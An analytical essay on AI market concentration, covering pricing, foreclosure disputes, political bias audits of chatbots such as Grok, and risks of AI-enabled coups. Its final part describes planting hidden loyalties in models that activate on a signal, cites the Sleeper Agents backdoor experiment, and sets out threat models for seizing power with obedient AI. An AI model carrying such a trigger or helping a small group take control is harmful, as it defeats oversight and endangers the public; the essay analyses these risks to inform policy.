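Here N is the number of firms, Y is national income, α is the share of income that people spend on the sector's products, and σ measures how readily they swap one product for another. F is the fixed cost that each firm pays at home, and φ is the access fee. If φ equals F, half as many firms survive at the same income. With α at one half and σ at 3 (illustrative values, not estimates), the loss of variety alone lowers real income by about 16%.

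The supplier can raise its fees until a firm would do better to go back to hiring people, and a monopolist will typically charge right up to this limit. The limit falls as displaced workers' wages fall, because hiring them becomes cheaper. If a government caps only one of the two fees, the monopolist raises the other, so Athey and Scott Morton recommend regulating both. They also recommend helping displaced workers into jobs where they are productive.

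How far this applies to a country depends partly on who owns the developers, because the model assumes that the fees go abroad. That assumption fits most countries better than it fits the United States. The effect on wages also depends on the sector that absorbs the displaced workers. If that sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, a higher access fee may even raise unskilled wages in money terms. The paper compares monopoly prices with lower ones, so it gives a reason to avoid monopoly but does not show whether two developers would be enough.

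Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask how a developer should set its prices if it cares about more than profit. (Restrepo is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) A developer that also values overall welfare should charge closer to the cost of each additional unit. But one that wants a stable labour market should, in the short run, charge more than a profit-maximising firm would, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers. This is compatible with double harm, because a price high enough to delay adoption protects jobs, whereas a monopolist that wants customers will choose the highest price at which firms still adopt.

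If a country imports AI and foreign shareholders receive all the profits, the country gains only the customers' surplus, which in the Cournot table keeps rising up to seven firms. It would want more developers than is best for the world, because foreigners pay for the duplicated training.

### Shutting out firms that build on models

A developer that sells its model to other companies often competes with them too. OpenAI, for instance, supplies models to makers of coding tools and has a coding tool of its own, Codex. Suppose it earns a margin m on each unit of model use and a further margin t when the customer also uses its own tool. If it cuts off a rival toolmaker, it loses m on the customers who switch to another model, but gains t on those who move to its own tool. With d as the share who move to its tool, the cut-off is profitable if:

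d × (m + t) > m, or d > m/(m + t)

If the two margins are equal, more than half the customers have to follow. That is unlikely if the rival tool also offers several other good models. So competition among developers protects firms that build on their models, even when a developer would like to favour its own products.

The dispute over the coding tool Cursor is an example of how this can happen. SpaceX, which also sells the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had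 broken contracts before. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic.

Users could have paid OpenAI directly and connected their own accounts to Cursor, but this would not have worked with autocomplete or background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). OpenAI also planned to withhold its future models from Cursor under the existing contract, which may matter more for a coding tool than losing the current ones.

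OpenAI dropped the plan. It extended access on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, now called Grok Build, will offer the whole GPT-6 family, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses about the reasons, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public.

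This is weak evidence that developers foreclose their customers. OpenAI gave another reason for its decision, Cursor hardly depended on its models, and the two sides settled without any known intervention by a regulator. But Cursor had a wealthy owner and a choice of models. A small company built around a single developer's model would have had much less bargaining power, and a contract the developer could end at a few months' notice would put its whole business at risk.

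A company can also foreclose rivals by giving them worse service. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open-weight models, for $12.9 billion. The site hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia's competitors use it to test their chips and tune them to popular models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use the site. Critics pointed out that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware.

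NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face* reports that the American Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. The department has also examined Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Such inquiries don't always lead to lawsuits. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the companies still expected to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned that month, though he later returned, and developers wondered whether Nvidia would keep supporting open models without him. Customers who rely on a chief executive's promise have little protection if he leaves.

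The purchase could weaken competition among frontier developers even though it would not remove any of them. Open-weight models are the main alternative for customers who find the leading developers too expensive, and a less neutral Hugging Face could make those models harder to run on cheaper chips.

### Partnerships with cloud companies

Cloud companies can also favour some developers over others. In January 2025, staff at the American Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue and some rights of consultation or control, and that the developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their partners' computing services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud provider,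 leave other start-ups short of computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about developers' technology and business.

Britain's competition authority had similar concerns. It counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, according to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025).

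The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, considers these fears premature. Its *Antitrust and AI*, a summary of testimony to Congress, argues that partnerships give start-ups patient capital and help them grow faster. It also argues that cloud companies compete with each other, so a developer turned away by one can go to another. On this view, the large technology companies' heavy investment in AI is evidence of competition, because a company that wanted to suppress AI would be unlikely to fund it.

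Later events partly support ITIF's position. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in reported revenue with money and computing power from Amazon and Google, and might not have done so without them. But much of its revenue now comes through the clouds of companies that sell competing models. A partnership can therefore add a frontier competitor while making it easier for the cloud company to put pressure on that competitor later. This is a reason to examine exclusivity and access to information rather than restrict the investment itself.

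### Agents that are hard to leave

If personal AI agents are as hard to leave as von Thun expects, their providers will be able to raise prices. Suppose teaching a new agent one's preferences and reconnecting one's accounts takes time and trouble worth $120. Over a year, the current provider could charge up to $10 a month more than an equally good rival before it would be worth leaving. Providers may therefore sell agents cheaply at first because they expect to recover the money from users who stay, so low prices now would not show that the market will remain competitive.

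The large platforms also have a head start in finding users. As von Thun points out, Google bundles its Gemini agent with Search and Android, Meta offers Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft includes Copilot in Office. He worries that a dominant agent could charge sellers high commissions and steer its users towards whatever earns its owner the most. Even if the agent were free, users would then pay for it through higher prices on their purchases, and might never notice.

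The proposed remedies mostly aim to make switching easier. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) calls for agents that users control, with public access to computing power and to models that platforms do not own. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald) proposes a right to export memories, chat histories and uploaded files in standard formats. Exported memories would make leaving easier, but they would not give the new agent access to WhatsApp or to a user's bank. That would take a separate rule requiring those companies to accept outside agents.

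Von Thun concedes that the market for agents is still competitive, but wants governments to act before that changes. Barnett (2026) criticizes intervention based on such forecasts as "precrime antitrust". They disagree partly about how much harm mistakes would do. A duty to let users export their data would do little harm if agents turn out to be easy to leave, whereas a ban on bundling would take away a convenience many people want.

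### Market power as a reward for innovation

Companies may spend less on new models if competition removes the profits those models earn. In a 1992 model of economic growth by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, the firm with the latest invention earns monopoly profits until someone else improves on it. Those profits pay for research, so a government that eliminated them would slow growth. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that some market power encourages AI developers to innovate. Athey and Scott Morton also acknowledge that restricting profits too aggressively could weaken the incentive to build frontier AI.

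But a monopolist may have less reason to innovate than a firm with rivals, as Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962. In the Cournot example, a new method that cut the cost of a unit from 20 to 10 would raise a monopolist's profit before fixed costs from 1,600 to 2,025, a gain of 425. If several firms instead sold identical products at a price of 20, and only one discovered the method, that firm could charge just under 20, take the whole market of about 80 units and earn about 800, where before it earned nothing. The monopolist gains less because the new profit partly replaces profit it already had.

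The competitive firm gains only if it can keep the method to itself for a while. If its rivals could copy it the next day, the 800 would disappear and the research might not be worth doing. So competition encourages research before an invention, but instant copying afterwards discourages it. In 2005, Aghion, Howitt and three co-authors combined these effects and found that innovation rises with competition and then falls, in an inverted U. Evenly matched firms innovate to escape their rivals, but a firm that is far behind may give up if catching up would only bring it into a price war.

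The leading AI developers are close in capability, so more competition among them would probably encourage research. Followers copy quickly, but the rewards for being ahead still seem large. For example, Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year while cheaper models were gaining customers. A rule that forced developers to publish their best models immediately could harm innovation more than another competitor would.

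A company can also fund inventions and then choose not to sell them. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, whose work led to the semiconductor and the laser. Corrigan recounts that AT&T held back the answering machine, fibre-optic cable and the speakerphone because it feared they would undermine its business. He also cites research showing that large firms spend more on research than small ones but use the money less efficiently, and tend to improve existing products more than they create new ones. This is a reason to want newcomers as well as large incumbents. Not every unreleased AI model reflects market power, however, since developers also hold models back because they are unsafe.

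### National champions

Governments sometimes want a few very large companies at home so that the country can compete abroad. In the United States, the rival is usually China. The Indian Express reports that supporters of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face argue it would strengthen American open-source AI and help keep the country ahead. Corrigan accepts part of the general argument, because large firms spend more on research and their size helps them compete with foreign companies.

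Corrigan nevertheless thinks that competition sustains American leadership. For years, he says, the leading American companies all focused on building ever larger language models, which left them unprepared when China's DeepSeek offered comparable performance at a lower price. He suggests that a more diverse American industry might have produced such a competitor itself.

That is hard to verify. The United States already had several fierce competitors, and they still converged on the same approach. Chinese developers also had a reason to use less computing power, because American export controls limited their access to chips. DeepSeek's success is better evidence for the value of firms that try different methods than for having more firms. China's record also counts against the idea that a country needs a single champion, since DeepSeek and Moonshot are separate companies.

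The argument for a domestic developer is stronger in countries that import AI, because a domestic developer would keep more of the fees at home and give the government an alternative when it bargains with foreign suppliers. Athey and Scott Morton also raise the possibility that a hostile trading partner could gain control of a dominant provider. But customers of a domestic monopolist would still pay monopoly prices, and its owners might use their political influence to avoid taxes. A government could get much of the benefit by supporting a domestic developer while continuing to let foreign ones compete.

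### A minimum number of firms, or only contestability?

In theory, one firm can serve customers better than three if entry is easy enough. Suppose that in the Cournot example a newcomer could enter, undercut the existing firm, and leave again without losing its fixed cost. The existing firm would then have to charge no more than its average cost:

100 − Q = 20 + 100/Q

This gives a price of about 21.3 and a total surplus of about 3,099, compared with 40 and 2,700 for three firms that face no threat of entry. The threat of entry lowers prices without anyone paying to train a second model.

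The threat of entry is weak at the frontier because a developer that leaves the market cannot recover what it spent on training. Once a newcomer has paid for its model, the existing firm can cut its price to 20 and leave the newcomer with a loss. A newcomer that foresees this may never enter. The threat is more credible for ordinary work, because anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model that someone else paid to train.

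Economic harm is therefore a reason to keep the market contestable for most uses of AI, and to keep a small minimum number of developers for the tasks that only frontier models can do. It is a strong reason to prevent a fall from two developers to one, and usually a good reason to prevent a fall from three to two. It is little reason to preserve five or seven, unless they offer products that customers would miss. It also doesn't justify writing a fixed number into law, because the best number changes with training costs and market size.

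Most customers may benefit more from being able to switch between models, and from toolmakers being able to buy access to those models on fair terms, than from having another frontier developer. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, a binding duty to keep the platform equally open to all chips could do more for competition than a fourth frontier developer would.

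## Do several developers protect the range of political views?

People ask AI models what a party stands for, whether a tax is fair, or how to argue against a new law. If most of them use the same few models, whoever decides how those models behave can influence public debate. The plurality argument for limiting concentration is that no single owner should have so much influence, however cheap or good its models are.

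Competition for customers is a weak check on this influence, because users cannot easily notice it. A newspaper's critics can read the same edition as its readers, but an AI model answers each user in private. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that someone who gets a balanced answer cannot know that another user got a partisan one. Von Thun expects personal agents to take readers and advertising revenue from news outlets, which would leave people with fewer ways to check what their agent tells them.

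Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a few developers could harm democracy by gaining outsized influence over the information people receive and by using their growing wealth to gain political influence. The second harm works through lobbying and donations, so it could occur even if the developers' models always answered fairly.

### How far a model can shift opinion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI raised agreement by about 14 points more than the control conversation. It beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, winners of a persuasion tournament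 by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the topics and could win £1,000.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could rarely tell which were false. Anyone trying to stop an owner from misleading people therefore could not count on the audience to object.

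Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If half of a country's adults had one such conversation with the same developer's model, average support for the proposal would be about one point higher some months later. If four developers shared those users equally and only one steered its users, the shift would be about a quarter of a point. That could decide a very close referendum but few other votes, unless the effects of repeated conversations add up, which nobody has yet tested.

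The experiments probably overstate what an owner could do through an ordinary chatbot. The researchers told the models to persuade, and paid people to take part in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. A chatbot that argued this hard in response to unrelated questions would soon lose users. A less conspicuous way for a developer to gain influence, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, is to decide which positions its models will argue for. This can work even if every campaign has equal access to the models. A second developer helps because a campaign that one refuses can go to the other.

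### Grok and its owner

The clearest case of an owner changing a model's politics is Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. According to Timoneda, xAI's leadership presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considered too "woke". After an early audit found that Grok leaned left, the leadership promised in 2023 to make it more neutral. By 2025, Grok's answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right.

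Some of the changes that year took only a few lines of text. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and started to publish its prompts. In July xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", according to an NPR report cited in *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of models' political values. xAI then removed the instruction.

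These episodes show how quickly an owner can change what a model tells millions of people, but also that people notice crude changes. Timoneda found a change that was much harder to notice. He ran scripted conversations in which otherwise identical users revealed different political views, then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

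In February 2026, when Grok 3 took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. By July, Grok 4.3 gave liberals answers between about 4 and 5, but still gave strong conservatives answers that averaged 0.83. With refusals counted as 5, the overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an audit that reported only that average would have missed most of the change. Timoneda cannot tell whether xAI intended the change.

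Other studies disagree about Grok's political leaning. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations place Grok with the left-leaning majority of models, while another classified it as the only right-leaning model of eight. Whatever its leaning, anyone who disliked Grok in 2025 could use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini instead. If Grok had been the only frontier model, they would have had to use it or go without a frontier model.

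### Turning wealth into political influence

Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, described in 2017 how a company can use money to gain political power and then use that power to make more money. He called this loop the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence. A frontier developer might lobby for a licensing requirement that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet, earn more once they leave the market, and spend some of the extra profit on lobbying for more such rules.

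AI companies already spend money on politics. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Campaign contributions have been larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulating AI. These sums do not measure how much influence the donors gained.

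A merger could increase lobbying by removing a free-rider problem that Mancur Olson described in 1965. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the industry and a campaign for it would cost $40 million. A monopolist would pay for the campaign. Two equal firms would each gain $50 million, so either might still pay alone. Three equal firms would each gain only $33 million, so the campaign would happen only if they shared the cost. But firms often do share such costs through trade associations.

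Having more developers protects the range of political views more reliably when their interests conflict. Anthropic's donation went to a group opposed to Leading the Future, and if the two companies merged, one side might lose a major donor. Having more developers offers little protection on questions where they all want the same thing, such as cheaper electricity for data centres. If a developer with OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10 billion were broken up, its successors could still afford to lobby. Limits on donations and fuller disclosure address this harm more directly than a minimum number of firms.

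### Do more developers bring more views?

Models from several independently owned developers could still express nearly the same political views. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested this before Sweden's 2026 election. They gave models from six developers 77 kinds of writing task, such as essays and speeches, on each of 107 policy proposals. When the prompt did not ask for a side, they scored the text from −2 (against the proposal) to +2 (for it), then averaged the scores for each model on each proposal.

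The models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral had similar profiles. OpenAI's differed mainly in being more neutral, usually responding with balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok differed most in the positions it took. For instance, it scored +1.2 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged about zero.

A formula shows what such similarity does to the benefit of having more developers. Suppose each developer's model pulls its users for or against proposals, and the pull has variance σ² across proposals. If n developers have equally many users and the average correlation between their models is ρ, the average pull on the public has variance:

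σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

If the pulls of six developers were uncorrelated, they would largely cancel out, and the variance would fall to a sixth. In the Swedish results the average correlation is about 0.77, so the variance falls by only 19%. The reciprocal of the part in square brackets is the number of fully independent developers that would reduce the variance as much, which here is 1.2. Without Grok, the average correlation among the other five rises to 0.85 and the number falls to 1.1. Adding another developer much like those five would hardly change that number.

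This calculation counts all agreement as a loss of plurality, although models may agree because the evidence is good or because nearly everyone supports a proposal. The scores also come from another AI model, and human coders have not finished checking them. Still, Grok's effect suggests that one owner with a different outlook may widen the range more than several owners with similar outlooks. But Grok, which adds most to the range, is also the best-known example of an owner's control over a model, which is awkward for the plurality argument.

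Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found even more agreement on a Swiss voting questionnaire. All 66 models he tested fell in a narrow band left of the parliament's centre, whether they came from China or the West. He measured agreement on answers coded 0 (no), 25 (rather no), 75 (rather yes) and 100 (yes):

Agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (a − b)² / 100²)

Here a and b are two respondents' answers to the same question. Leading models from 19 families agreed with each other 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians in the same party. Because the formula squares differences, small ones barely lower the score, and two respondents who differed by 25 points on every question would still agree 93.75%. But the politicians were scored on the same scale, so the models agreed more than members of one party, who are usually thought to hold similar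 views.

The agreement weakened when Barmettler gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and made them vote. Their left-wing lean disappeared, and their votes matched the actual results in 60% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. Grok voted yes only three times. Some models may have remembered the results, since the referendums dated from 2021 to 2026. Even so, models that answer general questions similarly can evidently vote differently on a particular law.

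Models from different developers can also differ in how often they take a position and with whom, even when their views are similar. In the abortion conversations Timoneda studied, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position 93% of the time, and Google's Gemma 4 never did. Claude took one 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and 3% of the time with everyone else.

Outside politics, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests. The study represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and measured how closely two lists point in the same direction, where 1 means the same direction. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

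Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request look alike on this measure. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so answering the same request doesn't explain all the similarity. Without human answers to the same requests, nobody can tell whether models' answers are more alike than people's. The Swedish and Swiss studies are better evidence for the plurality argument because they measure political positions and compare them with those of politicians or parties.

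### Why separate firms give similar answers

Developers start by training their models on much of the same internet text. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that changing the language of the question shifted their positions more than any other method. This suggests that some political leanings come from the training text, since each model has the same developer in every language but learned from different writing in each. Training on text that other models wrote may make models even more similar.

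Later training can push models the same way. Developers commonly have people rank several answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones those people preferred. Barmettler cites research in which this training moved models towards the opinions of liberal, higher-income groups. If developers hire similar people and give them similar guidelines, their models may converge even if no owner intends it.

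Large developers also have a commercial reason to be cautious, because a partisan answer from a popular model can be reported as the company's own opinion. The economist Peter Steiner showed in a 1952 study of radio that competitors may all serve the same majority. Suppose 700 people want a cautious model, 200 a conservative one and 100 a progressive one, and nobody will use a model of another kind. The first three developers will all make cautious models, because a third of 700 is 233 users, which is more than 200. A fourth would get more users by making a conservative model than by sharing the 700 four ways.

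A single owner of three models would make each one a different kind, since a second cautious model would attract no new users. This would give people more variety than three competing developers would, but the owner could politically bias or withdraw any of the three.

A developer can also attract all 1,000 people with one model that adapts to each user. In Timoneda's test, GPT-5.5's answers on abortion averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. If every developer did this, people could switch between many models and keep hearing views close to their own.

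### Remedies that leave the number of firms alone

If the problem is that models share a default outlook, letting users change it may help more than adding a developer. When asked to argue a particular side, the models in the Swedish study argued for a proposal in 83% to 93% of cases and against it in at least 97%. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that using different prompts made models' answers more varied. But users have to know that another view exists before they can ask for it, and many will never change the default. User choice also gives no protection when a developer forbids its model to argue for something.

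Requiring developers to publish their system prompts would expose some deliberate steering. But it would not have prevented Grok's behaviour in July 2025, since xAI was already publishing prompts by then. Prompts also don't reveal what a developer did in training, or any filters that change answers afterwards. Timoneda wants developers to report, for several topics, how often a model takes a position, whether that frequency or the answers themselves depend on the user's politics, and what the model's refusals imply. Developers could repeat the test with every new release.

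Such tests would need a common method. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that models' measured political positions depended on whether researchers filled in templates or had an AI write the prompts. Auditors would also need access to old versions of the models. Grok 3 is no longer available, so Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only because he had saved his earlier conversations.

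A duty to be neutral is harder to define. It could mean giving everyone the same answer, presenting both sides equally, or taking no position. Gemma's refusal to take a side on abortion meets all three definitions but is of little use to someone who wants an opinion. On climate change, presenting both sides equally would misrepresent the evidence. A narrower duty would forbid developers from treating users differently because of their politics without telling them. Auditors could test for that with Timoneda's method without deciding which opinions are correct.

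### Who decides what counts as balance?

A government that judges whether AI models offer enough political variety could use that power to favour its own views. Timoneda notes that China's rules for generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" models, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. His order applies only to what the government buys, but it shows how easily a neutrality rule can favour one side.

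American law also limits such rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court wrote that a government may not change what private companies publish merely to achieve a better balance of views. The case did not concern AI models, whose answers may or may not count as their developers' speech.

This objection is more serious for neutrality duties than for limits on ownership. An authority can count independently controlled developers without reading their models' answers, although Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several of them may depend on the same cloud company or distribution platform. Officials can also abuse ownership rules, for instance by approving a merger because the buyer is friendly to the government. Published criteria and appeals to a court would reduce that danger.

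The evidence supports using merger control to keep several independent owners, mainly to limit the harm if one of them steers its users' political views. It gives much less reason to expect a fifth or sixth developer to bring a new outlook. Public funding could help groups with different outlooks build models, and Narechania and Sitaraman include public options among their remedies. A state-run model would add an independent source only if ministers could not write its instructions.

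## Does having several developers make it harder to seize power?

Seizing power normally takes many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the ministries running, and enough people have to go to work for the economy to function. Any of them can refuse. In August 1991, opponents of reform in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

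Advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader whose AI systems can fight, administer and do research depends much less on people who might refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that a small group, or even one person, could then take over an established democracy. Nobody can test this forecast directly yet, because it concerns AI that is better than people at most kinds of work, including military work.

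"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power: a leader builds an AI workforce loyal only to that leader, someone builds secret loyalties into AI systems that others rely on, or a few people gain exclusive access to decisive AI capabilities.

### How much the number of developers matters

A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow only the leader's instructions. The leader could do this openly and justify it as a way to save money. Having five developers gives little protection, because the leader needs only one of them to supply obedient systems. It helps more if the army uses AI from several developers and no single official can change the instructions for all the systems. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

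A developer's chief executive, or a spy on its staff, could give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to behave normally until it receives a signal. By then, armies and ministries might depend on it. Part of this is already feasible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Helping with a coup would take far more than reacting to a date, but the experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still contain a trigger.

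Suppose each developer has an independent 10% chance of employing someone who plants such a loyalty. On average, 10% of a country's AI systems will then be compromised, whether one developer supplies them all or five supply a fifth each. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that one person controls all of them. With five, there is a 41% chance that at least one is compromised, but each plotter would control only a fifth of the systems. Having more developers is safer if a fifth is too little to seize power. But a fifth of a country's armed drones might be enough if nobody could use the others in time.

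The number of developers matters most for the risk of exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. A second developer with a similar model ends that exclusivity and can help others defend themselves. As Anthropic's encryption attack showed, outsiders may not know what a developer's unreleased models can do.

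### One Western project or several

Some people propose combining Western efforts into one project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as people. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson compare this with keeping several projects. They give three reasons for expecting a single project to concentrate power.

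If the West had only one frontier developer, a hidden loyalty in its models would be harder to discover. Rival developers employ people with the expertise to recognise misconduct, and they have a commercial reason to expose it. They also compete to show customers that their models serve the user's interests rather than the developer's.

If there were only one project, people outside it would probably have worse access to advanced AI. A developer with competitors has to sell its best models or lose customers, whereas a single project could keep its best models for itself. The gap between insiders and everyone else would then grow, and insiders with much better AI than the courts, the press or the opposition would be harder to resist.

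The project would also be closer to the American government. Officials will work with frontier developers in any case, but they can involve themselves more deeply in one project than in five. The project would gain state resources, and the project and the government would become somewhat less independent of each other.

The project could be designed to reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and its charter could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. But Forethought points out that these safeguards would be policies that a powerful project could abandon. In a competitive market, by contrast, a company that stops serving customers loses money even if no one enforces a rule.

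Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because of the risks from concentrated power. They call their work a rough research note and think no one should be very confident in centralisation. They write that they could be wrong if protecting models from theft required having a single project, if regulation failed to restrain racing among several projects, or if someone found a robust way to govern one project. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher, and that a single project would reduce it substantially, could accept everything they say about power and still prefer a single project.

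Theft also affects who could seize power, because a thief gets the capabilities without the oversight. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on each. But it would also be a more valuable target, and if it were big enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson therefore leave open which arrangement would make theft less likely.

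### The case for one international project

A single project under one government would leave that government with most of the power. Advocates of an international project want several governments to share control. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such development everywhere else and share the benefits. If the ban worked, no company or national government could build up exclusive capabilities.

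The protection would depend largely on how members vote. Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed modelling an AI project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. Its members had votes in proportion to their investment, and the United States at first held a majority. A later agreement capped any member's share of the votes at 40%. If an AI project had the same cap and required a two-thirds vote to use its most dangerous capabilities, a member with 40% of the votes could block their use but not authorise it alone.

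Votes among member countries would not stop an international project's own staff from planting a hidden loyalty in its AI, and the country hosting the data centres could seize them by force. Spreading the data centres across several countries would make seizure harder. But a ban on rival projects would disband the teams that might otherwise notice misconduct or match the project's capabilities. An international project therefore offers better protection than a national one against domination by a single government, but it depends even more on its internal checks. It would also need the agreement of the United States and China, which are currently competing to lead in AI.

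### Willing partners and weak rivals

More developers also give a would-be usurper more places to look for help. Suppose each of n developers has a probability p of being willing to take part in a seizure of power, and each unwilling one has a probability b of stopping it, perhaps by exposing the plan or helping the authorities resist. One willing developer is enough. If the developers act independently, the attempt succeeds with probability:

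[p + (1 − p)(1 − b)]ⁿ − [(1 − p)(1 − b)]ⁿ

The first part is the chance that no developer stops the attempt. The second removes the cases in which no developer was willing to help. With p at 10%, the results are:

| Chance that an unwilling developer stops the attempt | 1 developer | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 19% | 27% | 41% |
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 18% | 18% |
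| 50% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |

A second developer lowers the risk only if b is above one half, whatever the value of p. The probabilities are invented, but the threshold shows how much the case for several developers depends on their ability to stop each other. A developer that would only refuse to take part does not make the public safer, because the usurper can turn to another developer.

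If one developer has a large capability lead, its rivals can have almost no chance of stopping it from seizing power, because they may not be able to detect or resist what its models do. If automated research keeps widening the lead, rivals that are a useful check today could stop being one within a few model generations.

Forethought suggests limiting the leading developer's advantage directly. The leader would have to sell rivals the trained parameters of any model that was trained with at most a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power is adjusted for improvements in training methods. If spending on computing power grows 3.1-fold a year and the cost of training a given model halves every eight months, effective computing power grows nearly ninefold a year, so rivals could get models about 13 months behind the leader's. If automated research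 sped up progress, the lag would be shorter. But a tenfold gap could still be decisive in a cyberattack, and each sale would create another copy for someone to steal.

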